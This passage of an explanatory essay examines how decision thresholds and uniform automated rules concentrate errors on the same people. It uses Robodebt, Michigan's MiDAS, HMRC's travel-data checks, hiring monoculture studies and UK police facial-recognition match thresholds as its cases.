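Under strict priority, the relative difference between groups can grow very large as resources shrink. If 41% of one group and 2% of another get a place, the first group's chance is about 20 times as high. Taking one percentage point from each leaves the gap at 39 points but makes the first group's chance 40 times as high, a change that an official watching only the gap would miss. Moon and Guha are writing about a benefit, but being investigated is a burden, so here the disadvantage falls on the group selected more often. A group concentrated at the top of the list may get little relief from a staff cut that spares nearly everyone else. Fixed shares would not necessarily be fairer, since they would send investigators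 to less likely cases, and the 70:30 split in the example was arbitrary.

The U.S. Bank case also shows that a capacity cutoff is easier to defend when the organisation doesn't set the limit itself. A city may have no more housing to give, but U.S. Bank was profitable and could have hired more investigators. The law also required its monitoring to match the risk. An organisation that limits capacity to save money is deciding which errors to accept, and it should have to defend that decision.

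### When nobody records the misses

An office that keeps no record of what lies below its cutoff can gradually lose the means to discover that the cutoff is wrong. Fremtind resolves 99.9% of its claims without an investigation and treats them as legitimate. Goldar and colleagues used data on 148 claims that the insurer had refused and reported for suspected money laundering, and about 2.5 million that nobody had investigated. Their best model ranked nearly two-thirds of the laundering cases within the top 2% to 6% of claims, but the insurer had already found those cases. If no investigator has noticed a scheme, its claims are labelled legitimate in the data. A model trained on them learns to give similar claims low scores, and a test on the same kind of data counts those scores as correct.

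Past staffing can influence the model too. The number of claims investigated at Fremtind varied over the years, perhaps because of changes in staffing, regulatory pressure and investigators' priorities. A model could learn to recognise busy periods instead of suspicious claims. Goldar and colleagues reduced this risk by removing some legitimate claims from periods with few investigations.

Child welfare agencies get more evidence about the cases they close, because someone may report the same family again. Of the highest-risk children whose cases Allegheny's screeners closed before the tool existed, nine in ten were the subject of another report within two years. This suggests that screeners were missing families who needed attention, but not every repeat report means they missed one. Vaithianathan and colleagues stopped using repeat reports as a prediction target partly because such reports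 can come from custody disputes.

A welfare office or a bank may get no second report. It can still record the score and rank of every case it does not investigate, and that day's cutoff, so that if a fraud is discovered later, staff can see how far below the cutoff it was. Without such records or a test of cases below the cutoff, the manager of the office that lost half its investigators would have trouble asking for them back, because the only visible result of losing them would be a rise in precision from 22.5% to 30%.

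## Why do the errors of a uniform rule fall on the same people?

An error rate doesn't show who the mistakes affect. Suppose a benefits office reviews the same 10,000 claimants every year, 500 of whom have seasonal jobs. If 100 officials each review 100 claimants and get 5% of them wrong at random, the office makes about 500 mistakes a year. A single rule that misjudges everyone with a seasonal job and nobody else also makes 500. After five years, the officials' mistakes would be spread over about 2,260 people, most of them misjudged only once, while the rule would have misjudged the same 500 people five times each.

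| After five years | 100 officials | One rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| People wronged at least once | About 2,260 | 500 |
| People wronged every year | Almost certainly none | 500 |
| Chance that repeating a wrong decision corrects it | 95% | 0% |

The rule makes a systematic error, which recurs in every case of the same kind, so a seasonal worker gets the same wrong answer however often the office runs the rule. The officials' errors are random, so a claimant whom one official has misjudged can ask for a second opinion and will probably get a better one.

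Real officials fall somewhere in between. They may share a prejudice, like the Dutch officials who gave women smaller student grants because women could sew, and a harsh official tends to stay harsh. But each official in the example sees only 100 claimants, while one person's mistake can reach all 10,000 when discretion moves to a system's designers.

### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used a rule like this to recover welfare payments, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The welfare department compared the income people declared each fortnight with the totals their employers reported to the tax office. If the two didn't match and the recipient didn't explain why, the department spread the employer's total evenly over the fortnights in the period. It assumed it had overpaid the person wherever this average was more than they could earn without losing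 benefit, according to the royal commission's description, reposted by the advocacy group Self-Employed Australia.

A student might earn $1,300 a fortnight for ten fortnights, then stop work and claim a benefit for the other 16. If the employer lists the job as lasting all year, the student's average income is $500 a fortnight. If the benefit allows earnings of up to $400, the department would conclude that the student hid income in those 16 fortnights, even though the student earned nothing and correctly reported that. The same calculation would be right for someone who earned $500 every fortnight. An expert who reported to the royal commission explained in The Conversation that averaging was especially unsuitable for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

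The scheme had approval from the top of government. In February 2015 the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed a minute agreeing to develop the proposal, according to LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales. The minute mentioned that averaging might require a change in the law. The proposal that later went to Cabinet omitted the plan to use averaging, and the royal commission found it misleading.

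The government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people (Mortgage Business) and recovered over $750 million from 381,000 of them (The New Daily, 2023). For a time, its letters had no phone number and did not explain how it had calculated the debt, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Recipients had to find old payslips and bank statements to prove that the average was wrong.

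In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income, and the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful late that year. In 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled every debt that relied on averaging, according to a summary of the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

### MiDAS

In late 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched MiDAS, a $47 million computer system that handled claims and looked for fraud. The state's technology department said it had designed MiDAS to run without human intervention, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016). The state's auditor general found that the system approved claims, paid them, and then reversed its approvals. It treated the resulting overpayments as misrepresentation by the claimants and demanded the money back.

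MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud by mid-2015. A state review of some of these cases found that 93% of the findings were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), a rate that the Associated Press (2017) specified was for findings the computer made by itself. The agency acknowledged that it had falsely accused about 20,000 people through such automated findings, and some of them faced criminal charges, according to Government Technology. Staff helped decide about 28,000 other cases, where the error rate was lower but still significant. This suggests that staff caught some mistakes, although the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways.

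In August 2015, the agency stopped making fraud findings without human involvement. The state agreed to broader reforms in 2017 and later chose a contractor to replace the system, according to Bridge Michigan.

### Child benefit and travel records

In August 2025 the UK's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), began using flight records to find parents who had moved abroad but still claimed child benefit. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, checked claimants against passenger data and listed those who appeared to have been away for at least 12 weeks. HMRC then suspended their payments and asked them to prove they lived in the UK.

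HMRC's 2024 pilot had gone well. In 13% of the matches it investigated, HMRC found evidence in its payroll records that the claimant still worked in the UK, and did not suspend the payments. It suspended payments in the rest and judged 61% of those claimants ineligible, according to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog. A cross-government board then recommended wider use of the data.

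In May 2025, however, HMRC staff had decided at a workshop to drop the initial payroll check. No senior official was responsible for the exercise, and HMRC did not tell the board about the change. The Home Office also searched five years of travel instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun.

By October HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. Many had cancelled a trip, or had flown out and come home by ferry or train, which the flight data did not cover. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), told Parliament that the claimant was eligible in about 14,400 (61%) of the 23,700 cases closed by July 2026. The exercise also identified 9,300 ineligible claimants and protected about £60 million.

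In Northern Ireland, 744 of the 826 people affected (90%) were eligible, compared with about 60% elsewhere. Anyone there who flew abroad, returned through Dublin and crossed the land border could appear never to have come back. The same rule applied throughout the UK, but it was much less accurate in Northern Ireland because this was a common way home.

### When staff no longer limit the number of mistakes

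MiDAS issued findings itself, so it could make many more mistakes than a small team of investigators could. Two professors who complained to the US Department of Labor said it produced far more fraud findings per case than staff once had. One of them told Michigan Public (2015) that the system might send a claimant five or six notices of ineligibility instead of one, followed by a fraud accusation for each.

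HMRC says that its staff suspended every payment manually, so removing the limit does not require full automation. It had planned to use experienced investigators, but they were not available in time. The shortage could have slowed the exercise, but HMRC brought in temporary staff and dropped the payroll check, which it considered too complicated for them at first. The National Audit Office reported that new enquiries rose from a few hundred a week in August to 5,240 in the week of 20 October.

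Much of the work of checking the cases passed to the people under suspicion. HMRC sent those who had travelled to European countries a form with more than 70 questions, and had handled over 22,500 calls about the exercise by February 2026. The Australian department also hired temporary staff to deal with inquiries. An agency that counts only the time it takes to send a notice will therefore underestimate the burden of its mistakes, even before it considers the harm to claimants.

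### When several institutions make the same mistake

A welfare claimant usually has only one agency to deal with, but a job applicant can try another employer. Applying elsewhere helps less if the employers use the same algorithm, a situation known as algorithmic monoculture.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved with a simple model in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. Two firms hire in turn from the same candidates, each taking the highest-ranked person left on its list. A firm can rank candidates using its own interviewers or an algorithm that is somewhat more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the second firm hires from the same ranking as the first, including any mistakes, whereas its own interviewers would have judged the candidates independently. Under certain conditions, each firm does better with the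 algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

This loss may be small. Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm, and ranking errors follow the Mallows model, a standard formula for noisy rankings. Interviewers put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Both firms will choose the algorithm, and their two hires will be worth an average total of 2.47, compared with 2.48 if both had used interviewers. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in one type of hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. But the total value of the hires doesn't show whether the same people lose out every time.

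*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) compared the share of people whom every system fails with the share expected if the systems failed people independently. If two lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants, both would wrongly refuse 1% if their mistakes were independent. If the actual share is 5%, the ratio of actual to expected is 5. In tests on three public datasets, systems trained on the same data reliably had higher ratios. Building systems on the same large pretrained model had mixed effects, depending on how the developers adapted it.

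Toups and colleagues reported in 2023 that machine-learning systems in commercial use also tended to fail the same people. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues extended the 2023 method to about 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers, all screened by one company, pymetrics. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, and a model for each job scored the results. A score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend", which usually ended the application.

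The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If the decisions were independent, roughly 3% of people who applied for four jobs would have received no recommendation. The actual share was 10%. Only 522 people applied for ten jobs, and 4% of them, about 21 people, received no recommendation. One reason the same people were rejected repeatedly is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so a single poor performance could count against the applicant at several employers.

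For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment that had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, and found that rejections matched what independent decisions would produce. The two datasets differ in many ways, including the types of job, so the contrast does not prove that the shared supplier caused the difference. The researchers also had no measure of how well the applicants would have done the jobs, so some may have deserved every rejection. When they ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, every applicant passed at least 52. But people apply for only a few jobs, and in a simulation they needed 25 applications to have a 99.9% chance of at least one recommendation, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

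### Do different language models reject the same people?

Employers that use different language models may still get the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

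Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate real CVs, then simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same type of job. If 20 employers chose independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the employers used varied language models, about 20% got none. If every employer used the same model, 75% would get none, because they would all interview the same people.

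The effect on jobs is less clear. In a second simulation, 30 employers each hired one person from 60 applicants, so 30 people got jobs whatever software the employers used. When the employers shared a single model, successful applicants had more offers and got jobs they preferred, but applying to 30 employers instead of one only roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job. When the employers' preferences were unrelated, it multiplied the chance by about seven.

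*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) found that agreement between models is also not always a mistake. The study had ten models from different developers choose between pairs of invented applicants, and counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine models usually preferred the rival. Random choice would have excluded about 1% of applicants. The models excluded 5.6% in their raw form and 17.3% after post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant.

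Most of the increase probably came from better judgment, because the post-trained models gave more weight to how well an applicant's skills and experience matched the job. If one applicant is clearly weaker, all ten models should reject them. The age gap is harder to defend. When Bone and colleagues gave otherwise identical profiles different graduation dates, the models excluded 20.1% of applicants aged 45 to 58 but 14.5% of those aged 22 to 35. The test used short profiles and fairly small models, so the exact figures may not apply to the screening tools employers buy.

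### Is it worse to wrong the same people repeatedly?

*The Algorithmic Leviathan*, by the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, addresses this question. It distinguishes two meanings of "arbitrary", which the textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* explains. A decision is arbitrary in the first sense if officials apply the criteria inconsistently, and in the second if there is no good reason for the criteria, even if officials apply them consistently. In the chapter's example, a coach who picks runners by the colour of their shoes is arbitrary in the second sense.

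Creel and Hellman argue that arbitrariness is not usually a moral wrong in itself. It becomes a serious concern when the same algorithm, or several algorithms based on the same data, excludes a person from a wide range of opportunities. A runner rejected by one coach for wearing the wrong shoes can join another team, but could not compete at all if every coach used the same test. On this view, the wrong depends on how many other options people have as well as on the quality of the rule. Governments therefore need good reasons for their rules even when they use no algorithm, because a claimant can't apply to a different welfare department.

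Inconsistent officials also do harm. When two people with identical claims get different results, one of them has a fair complaint, and neither could have planned around the decision. In the example of the 10,000 claimants, the officials wronged more than four times as many people as the rule did. Even at equal error rates, either approach can be worse. Spreading the mistakes around may be worse if a single mistake can ruin someone, as a false fraud charge can, while the rule is worse if people can absorb one mistake but not five in a row.

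### When does one correction reach everyone?

The best argument for a uniform rule is that an agency can correct it once for everybody, whereas it would have to retrain 100 officials individually, and some would still make mistakes. HMRC's experience partly supports this. After restoring a simplified payroll check, it reinstated 5,327 payments by mid-November 2025. When it restarted the exercise in 2026, it excluded people from Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland, added ferry and rail records, and gave claimants a month to reply before suspending payments. Marks reported that claimants in almost half of the first 650 closed cases were ineligible, up from 39%. The eligible claimants still had to answer an enquiry, but those who replied in time kept their payments while HMRC investigated.

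The three agencies took very different amounts of time to act.

| Case | Warning | Agency stopped using the rule | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 | November 2019 | Almost three years |
| MiDAS | A judge's decision in April 2014 | August 2015 | 15 months |
| Child benefit | HMRC aware of problems by mid-October 2025 | End of October 2025 | About two weeks |

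In Michigan, Judge Winston Wheaton wrote that a claimant's fraud finding came from a "glitch" in MiDAS. The decision helped that claimant, but the agency kept making automatic findings for another 15 months. An appeal can reveal a systematic error, but others benefit only if someone looks for similar cases and has the authority to change the rule. In Australia, officials had raised the legal problem before the scheme began, so the delay was not due to ignorance. The government also had a reason to continue, because it was collecting money from the people it had misjudged.

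Within a few months of starting the exercise, HMRC faced press coverage and questions from a parliamentary committee. It also separately counted calls from the people affected, and these rose sharply in October. Total complaints about child benefit did not rise, so a manager who looked only at that figure would have missed the problem. HMRC already knew that something was wrong when it opened more new enquiries in the week of 20 October than in any other week.

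An error is harder to correct when several institutions share it. Each employer sees only its own rejections, and applicants rarely learn why they failed. A supplier such as pymetrics has the records to identify people whom many employers have rejected, and it can change its own models. Bommasani and colleagues want regulators to consider using their investigative powers to obtain such data. If models from ten developers all score the same older applicants too low, no single company has the records to detect the pattern, and fixing one model leaves the other nine unchanged. Bone and colleagues propose that regulators run standard tests across firms to measure how closely their biases match.

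## Who chooses the match threshold in police face searches?

Police forces across the UK search the same national collection of custody photographs with the same software, so one setting can cause the same kind of mistake in every force. The collection is part of the Police National Database and holds about 19 million images. Forces run around 25,000 face searches on it each month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the software. An officer uploads a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a shop's camera or a doorbell, and the software looks for similar faces. Police call this retrospective facial recognition because the picture comes from an incident that is already over.

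### Two settings

The software scores each photograph in the collection for its likeness to the suspect's picture and returns a list of candidates, ranked by score. Two settings determine which photographs the officer sees: the maximum number of candidates and the match threshold, which is the minimum score a photograph needs to appear.

Suppose the maximum is 20 and there is no minimum score. This is top-*k* selection again, so the officer gets 20 faces however poor the likenesses are. If the suspect is not in the collection, all 20 belong to the wrong people. With a minimum score, the same search might return three faces, or none.

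A match score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that two photographs show the same person, and one supplier's 0.8 is not comparable with another's. A police chief therefore can't get a threshold from the cost formula alone, and somebody has to measure how often the software is wrong at each threshold.

### What the national test found

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, did this in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) for the software in the Police National Database, version 5.5 of a product from the company Cognitec. Researchers photographed 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs. The collection included another photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches but not in 3,914 others, where anyone the software returned was a false candidate.

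| Minimum score | Correct match returned (person in the collection) | False candidate returned (person not in the collection) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

With no minimum score, the software put the correct photograph first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. Almost all the difficulty is in the other column, because police do not know beforehand whether their suspect is in the collection.

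For every 1,000 searches of each kind in the table, lowering the minimum from 0.85 to 0.80 finds 16 more people and returns false candidates in 25 more searches. Lowering it again to 0.75 finds only five more people and returns false candidates in 104 more searches, or about 21 for each extra person found. That ratio would be four times as high if only one suspect in five were in the collection. These are counts of searches, not faces, so a search that wrongly returns 50 people counts the same as one that wrongly returns one.

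### Whose faces come up by mistake?

The laboratory broke down the searches for people not in the collection by the group of the person in the picture, and found that the false candidates were spread very unevenly across groups.

| Group | False candidates at 0.70 | At 0.75 | At 0.80 | At 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11.6% | 2.4% | 0.04% | 0.0% |
| Asian | 43.7% | 18.6% | 4.0% | 0.2% |
| Black | 51.0% | 23.7% | 5.5% | 0.6% |
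| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 reduces false candidates in every group. The gap between the rates for Black and white people shrinks from 39 percentage points to about five, but the ratio between them grows from about 4 to more than 100. The ratio at 0.80 is very uncertain because the white rate at that threshold probably rests on a single volunteer. The difference between the rates is too large to be chance, even though the test included only 60 Black women.

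A false match harms someone in the collection who looks like the suspect and usually belongs to the same demographic group. To see how a threshold affects these people, the laboratory reweighted its results so the mix of suspects matched arrest records. In 1,000 searches for suspects who are not in the collection, with no minimum score, the top-ranked candidate would be a white man about 470 times and a Black woman about 40 times. With a minimum score of 0.70, only about 130 of those searches would return anyone, and the top candidate would be a white man about 38 times and a Black woman about 12 times.

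The threshold therefore raises Black women's share of the false top candidates from 4% to 9%, but it cuts the number of false top candidates who are Black women by more than two-thirds. Black women account for about 1% of the arrests. A Black woman whose photograph is in the collection is better off with the threshold, even though someone looking only at a chart of percentages would conclude the opposite.

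Officers also influence the mix of suspects when they decide which pictures to submit. The laboratory's reweighting showed that this mix can change who appears among the candidates more than the algorithm's bias does, and no threshold corrects for the mix.

At a threshold of 0.90, the software returned no false candidates, but a different disparity appeared. It found 99% of the Asian men who were in the collection but only 83% of the Black men. Such a miss puts nobody under suspicion, though it may leave a victim's case unsolved.

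### From 180,000 photographs to 19 million

The test was easier for the software than police work is. The volunteers' pictures were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and most showed the person facing the camera. A true match usually scores lower when the picture is a blurred frame from a security camera, so the same threshold will miss more suspects. The laboratory accepts that police may need to adjust the threshold to the quality of their pictures.

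The real collection is also about 106 times as large, which gives each search many more chances to find a lookalike. If every photograph had the same small, independent chance of a false match, a rate of 0.2% in the test would become about 19% against 19 million photographs, and 2.7% would become about 94%. The test found no errors at a threshold of 0.90, but zero errors in 3,914 independent searches would be consistent with a true rate of up to 0.08%, or roughly 8% at full scale.

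These calculations probably overstate the problem, because the test collection had equal numbers of men and women and of each ethnic group, while white men, who had the fewest false matches, make up most arrests. But they show why police can't take the live error rate from the laboratory's table and would have to measure it on their own searches.

### The threshold goes up for a month

Police chiefs knew about the bias more than a year before the public did. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reconstructs the events from documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces.

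The software dated from a 2021 upgrade. Home Office tests the next year found that it returned seven times as many correct matches as its predecessor but made more false matches for women than for men. In September 2024, police chiefs learned from a National Physical Laboratory review that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and anyone aged 40 or under. Their council ordered the threshold raised to a level that greatly reduced the bias.

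The higher threshold cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that would be a fall from 14,000 to about 3,500. Forces complained that a once effective tactic now gave them little of use, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

This fall may be a smaller loss for detectives than it looks, because a "potential match" is any face above the threshold, right or wrong. A search with no threshold would return one every time. We can't tell from the two percentages alone how many real suspects the police lost. Two invented explanations, for example, both fit the council's figures exactly.

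| Per 100 searches | Good pictures, few suspects in the collection | Poor pictures, many suspects in the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Suspects in the collection | 15 | 50 |
| Correct match, lower threshold | 15 | 45 |
| Only false candidates, lower threshold | 41 | 11 |
| Correct match, higher threshold | 14 | 14 |
| Only false candidates, higher threshold | 0 | 0 |
| Correct matches lost | 1 | 31 |

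If the first explanation is right, the forces complained about losing 41 useless results and one good one. If the second is right, the higher threshold made them miss two-thirds of the suspects they had been finding, and they had good reason to object. The test on volunteers' pictures supports the first explanation, because even a threshold of 0.90 lost few correct matches, but police pictures are often much worse than the volunteers'.

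Scottish figures suggest that most potential matches don't help investigations. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reports 57 positive matches or leads from 3,813 searches of the Police National Database, or 1.5%. Police Scotland may not have recorded every success, and its cases may differ from those in England. But if the rate was similar elsewhere, nearly all of the 56% were false candidates.

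The council could have settled the question by following up a random sample of searches that returned a face only at the lower threshold, as banks do in below-threshold testing. A month of complaints about fewer leads could not settle it, because the officers who complained noticed the missing candidates but could not tell which of them were wrong matches.

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of facial recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, told Wilding and Boffey that the episode raised the question of whether the technology is useful only to people who accept its biases. The answer depends on which column of the table above is more accurate.

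The Home Office and the council refused to say which threshold they went back to. The Home Office said that, at the setting police use, the software returned the correct match in over 99% of the test searches. In the laboratory's results, that rate is consistent with a minimum score of about 0.80 or lower. At those scores, at least one in ten searches for Black women who were not in the collection returned somebody else. The Home Office said the bias arose in "a limited set of circumstances".

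### Can trained staff catch the false matches?

The Home Office considers the threshold one safeguard, with others after it. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms, and police must look for other evidence before they act. After the test, police leaders reissued the training and guidance. If these checks worked perfectly, the only drawback of a low threshold would be the extra staff time, and it would be reasonable to accept dozens of false candidates to find one murderer.

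But the check is harder than it sounds, because a search of 19 million photographs returns the strangers who look most like the suspect, and a bigger collection contains closer lookalikes. Police in the London trial that Green reviewed also accepted far too many matches.

His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, examined the checks at the Home Office's request and published its report in November 2026. According to press coverage summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), some investigators did not know that a search result was intelligence and not evidence, and some made too few further enquiries before acting on a potential match. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on the result that they acted inappropriately.

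Inspectors also found users uploading blurred pictures or pictures with several faces. Poor pictures lower the scores of true matches, so this gives some support to the second explanation for the fall from 56% to 14%. It also suggests that refusing pictures too poor to search could be an alternative to a low threshold. Forces had also kept custody photographs they should have deleted, so some of the people at risk of a false match should not have been in the collection.

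The number of potential matches seems to have risen since the reversal. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a post by a company that sells face comparison software, cites the inspectors for a count of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. The rise from 56% might reflect a lower threshold, a larger collection, or a different way of counting.

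Nobody knows how often the checks fail. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database, according to the council's documents. But nobody has counted the people police questioned because of a false match, and they may never learn why the police came. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch said after the inspection that forces were failing to log their searches, which would also prevent them from counting their mistakes.

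The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), was among those who did not know about the bias. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said the office had learned of it only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The police chiefs had known for some 14 months. The ICO asked the Home Office for an urgent explanation and was still examining the matter in March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reported that the ICO's audits that year found forces complying less well with data protection rules in retrospective searches than in live recognition.

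The police chiefs' council chose the threshold, and the forces that used the system persuaded it to change its decision. The people in the photographs had no part in either decision, and the regulator that might have represented them found out afterwards.

### Replacing the algorithm

Better software can reduce both kinds of error. The police were debating where to set the threshold on version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, which the company released in 2020 and has since improved several times, reaching version 5.9. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the company says its upgrades have improved accuracy and greatly reduced the bias. In American government tests, the software's false match rate for the worst-affected group, West African women aged 65 and over, fell from 1.9% for a 2018 version to 0.5% for one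 submitted in 2024.

The Home Office has chosen a different supplier, Idemia, for a new national service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers. Idemia's scores run into the thousands. At any threshold between 3052 and 3981, the algorithm found every person who was in the collection and returned nobody for those who were not.

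Groups could not differ within the range of thresholds where the algorithm made no errors, but they did differ outside it. At a threshold of 2010, false candidates turned up in 8.2% of searches for people in their twenties and 2.8% for people over 41. At 7727, the algorithm found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women. With blurred pictures and a collection of 19 million, the error-free range may shrink or disappear. Police would then again have to choose between more false candidates and more missed matches, though probably with fewer of both than before.

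The police would also make that choice themselves. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025), on the Idemia test, says the evidence will inform the initial settings and that policing can consider later national changes "as a matter of operational policy". The 2024 decision to restore the lower threshold was also a matter of operational policy.

In December 2025 the Home Office planned to begin operational tests of the new algorithm early in 2026. But in November 2026 the inspectors reported that the algorithm in use was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, which suggests that forces were still using the Cognitec software at least during the inspection. That month, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) announced plans for a statute and an independent oversight body.

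### Live recognition

Live systems scan the faces of passers-by and compare them with a watchlist. Thirteen of the 43 forces in England and Wales used them as of March 2026, according to POST, Parliament's office for science and technology. A false match in a live system affects the person in front of the camera, and an officer may have only seconds to check it.

Some police systems use a threshold of 0.6 on the scale of a third supplier, NEC. In an earlier test of that software, published in 2023, the National Physical Laboratory found that at 0.6 it would pick out 89% of the people on a watchlist. It would also raise a false alert for about one passer-by in 6,000 with 10,000 people on the list, or one in 60,000 with 1,000 people. Whoever decides the length of the watchlist therefore influences the number of false alerts as much as whoever sets the threshold. At lower thresholds, the false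 alerts disproportionately affected Black people.

POST reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct, a precision of 99.5%. That is far higher than the Scottish figures suggest for retrospective searches, although the comparison is rough because a live system searches a few thousand faces instead of millions. Precision also doesn't count the people on the watchlist who walked past without an alert. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist who took the Metropolitan Police to court, says officers held him for 30 minutes after a wrong alert while he proved who he was.

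The threshold is also less secret in live use. Government logs of deployments at the port of Holyhead, such as *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, list it as 0.64. *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* (McConvey, 2026) reports that rules for immigration officers from October 2026 cover accuracy thresholds. The technology does not prevent police from disclosing the threshold for the Police National Database as well.

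A force can also switch the system off. Essex Police paused its live deployments after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). The police chiefs could have switched off retrospective searches in 2024, but they would have lost every correct match along with the false ones.

### Amazon's 80% default

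An argument about a threshold became public in the United States in July 2018. The ACLU used Rekognition, a face recognition service that Amazon sold to police and other customers, to compare every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 of the 535 members, or about 5%. People of colour made up nearly 40% of the false matches but only about 20% of Congress.

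The ACLU had used Amazon's default threshold of 80% similarity. Amazon replied that 80% was suitable for recognising everyday objects, not for identifying people, and that police should use 99%. Amazon ran its own comparison at 99%, with a collection of more than 850,000 faces, and found no false matches.

Both results can be right. Amazon showed that a stricter threshold removes false matches, but not how many correct matches a police force would lose. The ACLU showed what a customer would get by keeping the default setting. The disagreement was about who should be responsible for the threshold. Amazon advised customers but left the choice to them. However, many customers never change a default, so a supplier that sets it at 80% has in effect chosen for them. A supplier that believes police need 99% could build that threshold into the version it sells to police.

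The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, one of Amazon's best-known police customers, used neither figure. It told the news site Gizmodo in 2019 that it did not set or use a threshold. Its searches returned the five most similar faces, however low their scores, so Amazon's advice about 99% had no effect on them. Amazon's decision in 2020 to stop selling the service to police did affect these searches.

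### Lists with no minimum score

Washington County's approach was not unusual. In *Face Recognition Technology* (2016), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the FBI's main face search system returned between two and 50 candidates per search, with 20 as the default. In the FBI's tests, a list of 50 included the right person 86% of the time. The FBI had not measured how often the system returned the wrong people, because officials regarded the candidates as leads, not identifications.

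The Home Office makes the same argument about leads, and it has some force. A detective who knows that at least 19 of 20 faces must be wrong has a reason to be careful, while a single face that has passed a strict threshold may look more like an answer. But a list with no minimum score also hides the most useful possible result, that the suspect is probably not in the collection. In the laboratory's test, a threshold of 0.85 returned an empty list for 99.8% of the people who were not in the collection. Without a threshold, those searches would all have given an officer someone to investigate.

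Without a minimum match score, the limits have to apply to what police do after the search. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a face search linked him to a shop theft. Under a 2024 settlement, the city's officers may not arrest anyone based on a search result alone, or put someone the search identified in a photo line-up without other evidence. The line-up rule matters because the software picks people for looking like the thief, so a witness's choice of one of them is not an independent check.

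## May different groups be given different thresholds?

British police could have tried to even out the errors of their face searches by setting a stricter match threshold for Black women than for white men. A lender, a court or an employer could also apply different thresholds to different groups' scores. But equalising one kind of error usually creates another inequality, and separate thresholds are illegal in some fields, including American hiring.

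### One threshold, two groups

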